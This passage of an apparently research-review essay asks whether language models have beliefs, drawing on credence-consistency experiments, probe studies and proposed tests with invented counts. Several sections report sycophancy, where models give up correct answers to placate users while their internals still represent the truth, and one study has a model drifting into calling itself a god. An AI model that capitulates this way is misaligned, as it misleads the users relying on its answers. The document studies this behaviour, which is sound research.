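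Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale, or as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve attached conditions to the decision, in three framings. Some told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least a given threshold, some offered a bet that gained r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, and the rest stated that missing a sick patient was r times as bad as screening a healthy one.

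These framings are equivalent for an agent that maximises its expected score. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

p·r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1).

Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The threshold depends only on the payoffs, so an agent with a credence of 0.15 should say yes at 5% and 10% and no at 20% and 33.3%, however the prompt describes the choice.

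Their statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision j,

log-odds of yes = α_j + β_j · log[z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0.

Smolin and Wilder estimate α_j and β_j separately for each prompt. The monotonicity condition is that β_j is positive, so a higher credence always makes a yes more likely. Suppose β_j is 2 and the model is equally likely to say yes or no at a credence of 0.2. It will then say yes about 88% of the time at a credence of 0.4 and about 16% of the time at 0.1. A larger β_j would make the probability of a yes rise more sharply around 0.2. For the numerical report, they assume that the stated probabilities vary around z, which puts z on the probability scale.

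These restrictions matter because a single number can encode anything if the rule for reading it is complicated enough. For example, its digits could list all 16 answers, but a curve that only rises can't decode such a list. The statistical model also treats the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so z alone has to account for every connection between them.

### How well one number predicts

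Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves on one set of cases and tested their predictions on held-out cases. They inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the reports. The score was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and less capable models did much worse.

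Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, in case the answers depended on something besides a credence. Neither this nor using more flexible curves changed the predictions much. However, they analysed only cases where a model gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts. This excluded few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so that model's results may look better than they should.

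A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in the fitting. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves with one rule,

log-odds of yes = α + β · (log[z / (1 − z)] − log[t / (1 − t)]),

where t is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fitted α and β on two framings and predicted the third, fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, and then changed the framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the scores on ordering cases stayed close to 1, and the rule explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below its level in familiar settings.

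This transfer is difficult for the sceptic to explain. If a model had unrelated habits for medical decisions and bets, we could not predict its answers to bets about werewolves from its screening decisions. But the prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model could have estimated the probability from scratch each time and compared it with the threshold, without any credence about that patient beforehand. A dispositionalist can count such a reliable tendency as a belief, while a representationalist would want evidence that something inside the model stores and uses the estimate.

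Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, although they became more willing to do either as z rose. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. If so, a model that puts an event at 60% and refuses a favourable bet on it may have a stable credence that it translates badly into numbers or bets. These framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. A single numerical report from the best of them also achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive accuracy of all the other answers combined.

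### The same case after different reasoning

The experiment described so far estimates one credence for each model and case, but separate instances of a model may not share that credence. This matters for whether beliefs belong to models or to conversations. Smolin and Wilder tested whether instances share a credence, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. They had each model reason about each case five times without asking for a number. They then made five copies of each reasoning text and asked the model for a probability after each copy, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

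For a single case, about half the variance in the stated probabilities came from which reasoning text the instance had produced. If the probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an even split means that the averages for different reasoning texts have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so do the answers given after the same text. (Variances add, and 7² + 7² is roughly 10².) The one-half figure excludes differences between patients, which both levels of belief could reflect.

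In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder produced 20 reasoning texts per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers from an instance with different reasoning usually helped predict a given instance's answers, but answers from an instance with the same reasoning generally predicted them better.

The credence depends on the reasoning text, but other instances are still some guide to it, so it belongs partly to the model and partly to the instance. We can say that DeepSeek V3.2 thinks a patient is probably healthy, as a summary of what its instances tend to conclude, but an instance that has reasoned about the patient may hold a noticeably different view.

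The reasoning texts contain no new evidence about the patient, so an ideal agent would reach the same credence whichever text it wrote. Real agents can reach different conclusions by noticing different things, as a doctor might when reading the same file twice. This is another reason to measure the effect of an objection by comparing the same transcript with and without it, as Huang and Zhang do, rather than by comparing it with new conversations.

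### Updates and bets that do not fit

Seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave much less coherent answers when Pal and colleagues tested them on updating and betting. For the updating test, they showed each model some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient would be classified as diabetic. The model had to answer with only T or F, and they took its credence from the probabilities of those two characters. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. Like Atwell and colleagues in *BASIL*, they compared the second credence with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates.

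The stated and calculated credences differed by as much as 30% on average. On a measure that gives large gaps more weight, the mismatch was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate also predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the first, although the model had more information by then.

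For the betting test, Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They asked the model for a probability, then gave it a market price and $100 and asked it to bet. If the market price implies a probability of 25% and the model answered 35%, the model should bet on yes. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.35 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 13.3%, of the $100.

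No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and many, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more often than not. Most of them were able to bet correctly, since every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when the question was whether a fair coin would land heads.

Some of these contrary bets may come from differences between instances. If the price is close to the model's credence, a slightly different estimate in the betting conversation is enough to reverse the bet. But random variation should rarely reverse more than half of a model's bets. Learning the price doesn't explain the reversals either, because a model that moved its estimate partway towards the price should still bet on the same side, only less. Each model also mostly kept to the same side when the researchers gave it a different goal for its money, so the bets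 were consistent with one another but not with the stated probabilities. A simple habit such as backing the market's favourite could produce this pattern without any credence, so the sceptic's case is fairly strong for these older models.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found more mixed results when they tried several ways of getting models to take in evidence. They measured the information processing gap, which is how far an update departs from Bayes' rule. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the models seemed to follow a learned heuristic, which often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places.

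A gap between a model's update and Bayes' rule therefore doesn't show which of the model's numbers is wrong. A doctor might recognise a disease reliably but badly misjudge how often patients with it have a fever. A diagnosis calculated from her stated frequencies would then be worse than her own judgement. But in Pal and colleagues' tests, the calculated credence usually predicted the diagnosis better than the one the model reported, so most of the models can't be defended this way.

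### Why the results differ

Differences in model capability explain part of the conflict. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared pre-trained models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones also update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

The chance to reason seems at least as important. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify invented proteins from the results of invented laboratory tests. The prompt supplied all the relevant probabilities, so there was an exact right answer. Without reasoning, every model was far from that answer after only a few results, but recent open models came very close when they could reason. The researchers also used a version of twenty questions, where they judged the model against its own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal. With reasoning,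 Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its estimates for up to ten answers.

A model limited to one character can't write out any such calculation, which probably explains much of its poor updating. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears in both studies, was among the models that updated badly in one-character answers, but it closely approximated the right credences in a harder version of the protein task when it could write and run code. However, the protein task supplied the probabilities, whereas the diabetes test required the model to come up with its own.

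The difficulty of the questions also matters. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o's stated credences in a simple scenario were close to those implied by its earlier estimates. In another scenario, GPT-4o treated the evidence as conclusive in nearly all of its estimates, which makes Bayes' rule very easy to apply.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model's credence is 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.5 that it isn't. If it buys a ticket on each claim, for 60 cents and 50 cents, and the ticket on the true claim pays $1, it spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1. When the researchers asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of inconsistency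 they tested. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

They take the failures across conversations to reflect the lack of a persistent common representation. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest a less drastic explanation, because their strong models answered separate prompts as though using a single credence. A Dutch book is a strict test. In principle, credences of 0.61 in a claim and 0.40 in its denial are enough for one, though they would count as nearly perfect agreement under a statistical model that allows for some noise. Coherence within a conversation is also easier, since a model with its first answer in context can produce a second one that matches.

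A system can have coherent beliefs at one time and still update them badly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models' stated beliefs matched their choices of what to test next, but the models overreacted to new data. Smolin and Wilder kept the evidence fixed when they tested whether one degree of belief fits a model's answers to different questions, so their findings are compatible with poor updating.

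They conflict more directly with *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which found that models playing a game often didn't choose the action that was best given the beliefs they reported, or given the more accurate beliefs that probes found in their activations. A bias towards certain answer letters explained part of this. Choosing well in a game may also require working out what opponents will do, so some of these failures could come from poor planning by a model with a definite belief.

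### Consistency without disagreement

Strong models can be inconsistent even on easy questions when nobody objects. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. One task was to count the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants.

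A drop of this kind is unsurprising, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only about 89% of the time. The failures don't seem to come from a lack of ability, because the five best models succeeded at least once on every family in four attempts. Across the 18 models, the gap between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

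These figures probably overstate how unsettled strong models are about ordinary facts. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting mugs in a picture is a visual error, so it is weak evidence about whether a model has a settled view on Australia's capital. The scoring also measures reliable correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail despite being consistent.

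### What an objection might do to the credence

All of Smolin and Wilder's main tests use single decisions, a limit they acknowledge. Fitting one credence to a model's answers while the evidence stays the same doesn't show how long the model would keep that credence when challenged. A model could answer all 16 questions as though it had a credence of 0.95 and still abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"

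Pal and colleagues measured whether models kept their more confident answers more often when challenged. They found that confidence predicted persistence well in some models and very badly in others. A score of 1 means that the rate of keeping an answer always rose with confidence, and −1 means that it always fell. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it tended to abandon its more confident answers more often.

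Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's branching method to examine what changes when a user objects to a model's answer. They could replace the reasoning text with a conversation containing the objection, then ask each of the 16 questions in a separate copy of that conversation. If the model had only placated the user, its bets and decisions might still fit its old credence, despite what it told the user. If it had really changed its belief, they should all fit a new credence. If a single credence no longer fitted them, the objection would have destroyed the coherence that made it useful to attribute a belief to the model.

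## Are some beliefs more firmly held than others inside a model

A believer gives up some beliefs more readily than others. The AGM theory of belief revision represents this by ranking beliefs by how entrenched they are. This ranking explains little unless we can identify it before challenging the model's answers, because we could always say afterwards that the answers it dropped were the least entrenched. A ranking measured in advance could wrongly predict which answers the model will drop, so a correct prediction is informative.

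Judging by Pal and colleagues' results, a model's confidence in an answer is an unreliable guide to whether it will keep that answer. How firmly a belief is held may also be different from how confident the holder is. A visitor who has read one forecast and a farmer with thirty years of records may both think there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, but a second forecast would probably change the visitor's estimate more. Researchers have started to look for this kind of difference inside models.

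### How a probe works

Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long. To build a truth probe, researchers run many statements that they know to be true or false through the model and save the list, h, for the last token of each. They then fit a weight for every number in the list, and a constant b, so that

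probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, the probe's weights were 1.5 and −1, and b was 0. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produced the list (2, 1), the sum would be 2 and the probe would output 0.88. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" produced (0, 2), the sum would be −2 and the probe would output 0.12. The probe receives only these lists, not the sentences, and the model's own weights do not change.

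If a probe accurately classifies new statements as true or false, the model's activations contain information that separates the two. But the model might not use that information, and the information might reflect something that only correlates with truth in the statements tested.

### What a belief-like representation must do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for counting an internal representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

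- Accuracy: the readings are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. If the reading for "Canberra is the capital" is high, the reading for its denial is low, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- Use: the model draws on the representation, as one draws on a belief, to work out what to write.

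Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no single requirement is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France." When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something other than truth that matched it on the original statements.

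Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy. One method trains a probe without any labels, by giving it a statement and its denial and minimising

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²,

where q and q′ are its readings for the two. The first term penalises readings that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while two readings of 0.5 score 0.25. But a probe that detected what most Westerners believe would do just as well as one that detected truth. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests training several probes on many related claims together. If even the best probes remain incoherent, it notes, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed them. An incoherent reading therefore can't settle the matter in the sceptic's favour.

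Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' behaviour reliably, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were especially good for single attention heads. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence for belief-like representations, though changing behaviour by pushing activations along a direction doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction as a belief.

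These requirements apply to a model at a single point in time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should relate over time, but suggest that some should perhaps stay the same within a conversation even when the model receives new information.

### A score for stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn that suggestion into a measurement. They start from a condition proposed by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. An agent's belief P is stable if P stays probable enough to believe when the agent supposes any one of the things it doesn't disbelieve:

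Pr(P | x) > t for every x in X other than P.

Here t is the threshold for belief, and X contains everything the agent believes or is undecided about. A single failure makes a belief unstable, so Dies and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with a proportion, graded stability:

γ(P) = (number of x in X, other than P, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X, other than P)

Suppose t is 0.6, P is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and X contains four other statements:

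| Supposing that … | Probability of P | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.93 | Yes |
| Perth is in Australia | 0.94 | Yes |
| Parliament sits in Canberra | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.08 | No |

Then γ(P) is 3/4. The belief is vulnerable because the model doesn't disbelieve the claim about Sydney. If it did, that claim would drop out of X and γ(P) would be 1.

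To estimate these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates. They counted a statement as a belief if the probe classified it as true, and set t to the lowest probability of "true" among those beliefs. For Pr(P | x), they ran the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and applied another probe. They tested 12 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions.

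Beliefs about city locations were the most stable, with a typical average score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions. A belief's probability predicted a little under half of the variation in its stability. After accounting for probability, the same statements still tended to be unusually stable or unstable across different models. This pattern could come from the models' beliefs or, as Dies and colleagues acknowledge, from the statements and the shared measurement method.

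They then tested whether the score predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. They measured movement as the average absolute change in the probability of the model's original answer from one turn to the next. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, the movement would be (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.12.

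The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). A useless score would do at least this well about once in 29,000 tries if the combinations were independent, but they aren't, because the 12 models came from only four families and judged statements from the same three collections. The confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one, and it included zero in the rest. The difference was also small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge. Movement was counted in either direction, so a model that became surer of its answer under pressure would also count as having moved.

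A further difficulty is that Dies and colleagues trained the conditional probe to label "Given x, P" as true whenever P was true and x was either true or neither true nor false. If a model's beliefs were all accurate and the probe were perfect, every belief would score 1. Lower scores must come from mistaken beliefs, or from the probe classifying P less accurately when it follows another statement, usually about a different city or drug. Such a drop in accuracy isn't obviously what we mean by a fragile belief. Still, a score that measured only the probe's mistakes would be unlikely to predict even weakly how models respond to challenges.

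### Stability and entrenchment

We could rank a model's beliefs by graded stability, but that ranking would not be AGM entrenchment. Entrenchment determines which of two beliefs an agent gives up when it can't keep both, as with the two about parliament in the Canberra example. Graded stability tests each belief separately, and only against statements the agent doesn't disbelieve. A model confident that the capital is Canberra disbelieves the user's claim that it is Sydney, so that claim doesn't affect the score.

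AGM entrenchment and graded stability also treat conjunctions differently. AGM requires "p and q" to be as firm as the weaker of p and q. Suppose p and q each survive three of the same four suppositions but fail on different ones. Each scores 0.75, but their conjunction fails wherever either does, so it scores at most 0.5. A ranking by graded stability can therefore violate an entrenchment postulate even if the underlying probabilities are coherent.

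To test entrenchment, researchers would have to predict which of two linked beliefs a model will give up and then make it choose. A high score for "parliament sits in Canberra" might predict that the model keeps this belief after losing the one about the capital, but the experiment by Dies and colleagues doesn't test this.

### What changes inside when the answer changes

If a model changes its answer only to placate the user, its internal representations should still mark the original answer as true. Researchers have looked for this in several experiments, but their results seem to conflict.

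Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found large internal changes in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, then replayed conversations that another model had taken part in. In one, the assistant came to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. They summarised the probe's readings by a margin:

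margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

For general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about chakras, it became negative, meaning the probe now classified the false answers as factual. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers fell from 77.8% to zero on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

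The probe might have learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, rather than whether an answer is true. To reduce this risk, Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe partly on examples from an "opposite day" conversation, in which the user asks for false answers. The probe's readings still inverted in the later conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, though the conversation could instead have changed what Gemma believed about chakras. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side, whereas a sincere believer wouldn't change their mind with each turn. The readings also changed much less after a story that the conversation clearly presented as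 fiction.

Tran found something similar in ordinary question answering. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct became much less accurate after the user's next message. The probe's score rose by 0.38 on average when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked to answer again, and by 0.64 when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one that the user supplied. The score fell when a user talked the model out of a correct answer. On this model, the probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model was committed to keeping. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold in four other models when Tran tested the probe on questions that weren't in its training data.

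Other experiments suggest that a model's original view survives when it agrees with a mistaken user. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements with those that respond most strongly when a user states a false opinion. In 12 open models, 40% to 87% of these heads were the same. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with false opinions from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging plain statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads apparently help the model resist a mistaken user, and their signal is still present when it agrees anyway.

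Retraining had a similar effect. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3, sycophancy fell tenfold, but the shared heads remained. This suggests the training changed what the model does with the signal. However, the signal could represent something like "people rarely say this" instead of "this is false". The evidence that judgement survives the loss of the heads is also weaker for some models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after, the score expected from guessing between true and false.

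Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside models for the unstated premise behind an answer. They asked models to complete sentences such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is …". To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which the text never mentions. Scripted agents then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Just before the model answered again, Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the model into the words it is poised to produce.

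When the models gave in, Spain (or its equivalent in other questions) often remained among the 100 most strongly represented tokens. It appeared there more often than an unrelated control did, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, but by only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Ni and Zou hid the model's first answer, the difference was 25 to 43 points in all four models. The models could therefore work out the premise again from the question, without inferring it from their earlier answer.

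This is close to asking a model about parliament after it has agreed that the capital is Sydney. A model that really accepts Rome as the answer has to give up either the premise that the building is in Spain or the belief that Spain's capital is Madrid. The premise stayed active, which suggests that the model hasn't given it up, but it could have given up the belief about Madrid instead. The models also represented Italy, the premise behind the wrong answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened the representation of the original premise, only the two Qwen models went back to their original answers. They call what they found "a represented premise, not a belief".

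These experiments may conflict partly because the researchers read activations at different points. Lampinen and colleagues and Tran read them on the words of an answer, where they may reflect how well the answer fits what the assistant is now saying. Pandey read them just before the answer, as did Ni and Zou, when the model has processed the question but hasn't begun to answer. Ni and Zou had first tried to read a model's own choice of letter at the point where it reported a different letter on instruction. They knew what the model's own choice was, but their method never ranked it first in 1,000 cases. Failing to find the old answer at one point in the model is therefore weak evidence that it is gone. Taking both kinds of reading from the same conversations would show whether location explains the difference.

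*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined models that reason at length before they answer, and found that readings taken during the reasoning predicted whether a model would give in better than readings taken at the end of the user's prompt. The earlier readings were 55% to 68% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%, and the later ones were 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate. If a model had settled its view and decided to flatter the user before it began reasoning, that should have been easier to detect at the end of the prompt.

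Giving in may not be a single internal process either. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes probes trained to distinguish replies in which a model gave in from replies in which it held firm. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual disputes worked almost as well on disputes about opinions, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored only 0.61. A finding about how one model gives in on facts may therefore not apply to another model, or even to how the same model gives in on opinions.

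Representations that change during a conversation may also be tracking the evidence, as a good reasoner's should. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences of symbols from artificial systems whose hidden state changes over time. After each symbol, an ideal observer would assign a specific probability to each possible hidden state. Probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations better than controls did.

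### Whether probes find beliefs

Researchers usually train truth probes on labels for what is true in the world, so a probe might pick out true statements without revealing what the model believes. This matters most when the model is wrong. If Dies and colleagues' probe classifies a false statement as true, the model may believe the statement, or the probe may have made a mistake. Tran found that the score of a probe trained on correct answers rose when Qwen2.5-7B persisted in its errors. That makes it less likely that the probe tracked only facts about the world, but a model could be ready to repeat an answer without believing it.

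Friedman and Duede (2026) object instead, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, whatever she believes. Her acceptance guides what she writes, fits with the other things she accepts, and can extend to many subjects. A representation of acceptance could therefore meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. On Friedman and Duede's account, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to watch what the model does as its circumstances change.

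Researchers may find only the concepts they look for. Probes for the Othello board gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, someone who looks for truth may instead find a representation of what experts widely believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein would reply that behaviour is also limited evidence of belief. They turned to internal evidence because language models had few ways to act and no clear interest in winning bets, while researchers could inspect and alter every activation. The first reason has weakened since 2024, as models now carry out long tasks with many tools. But behaviour can still fail to show what a model believes, because a model that sincerely changed its mind about Australia's capital and one that was placating the user could act alike for a whole conversation.

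Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods altogether, and some of the best evidence combines the two approaches. Dies and colleagues made a prediction from activations and tested it on behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues changed the conversational context and found that the readings changed too. Varying the context in this way should separate belief from acceptance, and their result for the two arguing copies looks much more like acceptance than belief.

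Researchers could apply the same approach to the Canberra exchange by varying the evidence and the stakes separately. One set of conversations would keep the user's objection the same but attribute it to increasingly reliable sources. Another would keep the source the same but raise the stakes, for instance by having the model book a flight to the capital. If the model's internal readings and its actions both changed with the reliability of the source but not with the stakes, belief would be a better explanation than acceptance.

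## How to ask a model for its view and how far to trust the reply

Someone who wants to know what a model thinks about Australia's capital usually asks once. A single reply doesn't show whether the model changed its answer for a good reason, gave in to pressure, or never had a belief, but comparing conversations that differ in one respect at a time often does. This is much easier with models than with people, because a researcher can copy a conversation at any point and put a different question to each copy, so that no question influences the answer to another.

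### Seven tests of a changed answer

The tests start from a transcript in which the model has answered Canberra, preferably without a researcher having planted the answer.

1. Ask the question many times in new conversations, in several wordings, without naming a city.
2. Ask "Are you sure?" In other copies, just ask the model to answer again, for comparison.
3. Give a real reason, such as a page from an atlas that lists Sydney as the capital. In other copies, have the user say it's Sydney and give no reason.
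4. Have a stranger make the unsupported claim instead of the user, and state the same record of accuracy for both.
5. Ask whether parliament sits in Canberra, whether it sits in the capital, and something unconnected, such as what causes the tides. Ask these before the objection as well as after it.
6. Withdraw the reason. The user says that the atlas page was a forgery, but that she still thinks the capital is Sydney.
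7. Have the model book a flight to the capital in a setting where the user won't see the booking.

In the sixth test, the user withdraws her evidence but keeps insisting, so that only the pressure remains. If she also took back her opinion, a model that had updated on the evidence and a model that had placated her would both return to Canberra, and we could not tell them apart.

| Test | Legitimate update | Capitulation | Absent belief |
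|---|---|---|---|
| New conversations | Mostly Canberra | Mostly Canberra | City varies with chance or wording |
| "Are you sure?" | Changes no more than when asked to answer again | Changes more than when asked to answer again | Changes often, with or without the challenge |
| A real reason | Moves further for a better reason | Moves almost as far for no reason | Quality of the reason makes no difference |
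| Third party | Moves as far for a stranger with the same record | Moves much less for a stranger | Varies by chance, or repeats the last city named |
| Other beliefs | Answers about parliament change to fit, tides stay the same | Answers about parliament stay as they were | Answers about parliament conflict even before the objection |
| Reason withdrawn | Returns to Canberra | Stays with Sydney while the user insists | Withdrawal makes no difference |
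| Choices | Fit the new answer | Fit the old answer | Fit neither reliably |

The capitulation column describes a model that says something it doesn't believe. A model that trusts users far too much also capitulates, but its belief changes too, so its bookings and its answers about parliament will look like those of a model that updated properly. Only the second, third, fourth and sixth tests are likely to detect the excessive trust.

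### Which tests rest on the AGM postulates

A model that receives a bare challenge learns only that the user has asked whether it is sure. That is compatible with Canberra being the capital, so Vacuity requires a model that already believes Canberra is the capital to keep believing it. A theory of credences allows the question to lower the model's confidence a little. The questions about parliament rest on Closure and Consistency, because a model that accepts that Canberra is not the capital must give up at least one of the two sentences that together imply it is.

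The question about tides relies on Parikh's axiom P, since the AGM postulates don't require unrelated beliefs to stay the same. The sixth test relies on DP2, one of the disputed postulates for repeated revision. "The page is a forgery" contradicts "the page comes from a reliable atlas", so if a model accepts the atlas claim first and the forgery claim second, DP2 requires it to end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had known about the forgery from the start.

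AGM doesn't cover whether to accept the atlas page, or whether a stranger deserves as much trust as the user. Both depend on how reliable the sources are. The first and last tests, resampling and booking, aren't about revision. Resampling assumes that new instances of a model start with the same credence. The booking test assumes that the model is trying to get the traveller to the right city and that no separate rule governs what it books.

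### Four invented models

The counts below are invented. Each is the number of conversations out of 100 in which a model gives the response on the left.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, in a new conversation | 3 | 3 | 46 | 3 |
| Sydney, when asked to answer again | 2 | 2 | 44 | 2 |
| Sydney, after "Are you sure?" | 4 | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Sydney, after the user's unsupported claim | 8 | 80 | 49 | 60 |
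| Sydney, after a stranger's unsupported claim | 7 | 14 | 48 | 41 |
| Sydney, after the atlas page | 85 | 88 | 51 | 86 |
| Sydney, after the user withdraws the page but insists | 9 | 81 | 47 | 61 |
| Flight to Sydney, after the user's unsupported claim | 7 | 5 | 52 | 31 |
| Gives up a sentence about parliament, after the same claim | 8 | 6 | 50 | 30 |

Model A changes its answer almost only in response to the atlas, and it changes back when the atlas turns out to be a forgery. A legitimate update looks like this, but the counts don't show that the atlas deserved so much weight. If A started with a credence of 0.9 in Canberra and atlases are right 95% of the time, Sydney was the better answer. If it started at 0.97, its credence should have fallen only to 0.63, and it should have kept Canberra.

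Model B usually agrees with the user, rarely agrees with a stranger who has the same record, and still books the flight to Canberra, which is strong evidence of capitulation.

Model C names Sydney about half the time whatever happens, and an absence of belief explains this better than a credence of about one half. A credence of one half would have been the easiest to shift, and the atlas should have raised it to 0.95, but C still named Sydney about half the time.

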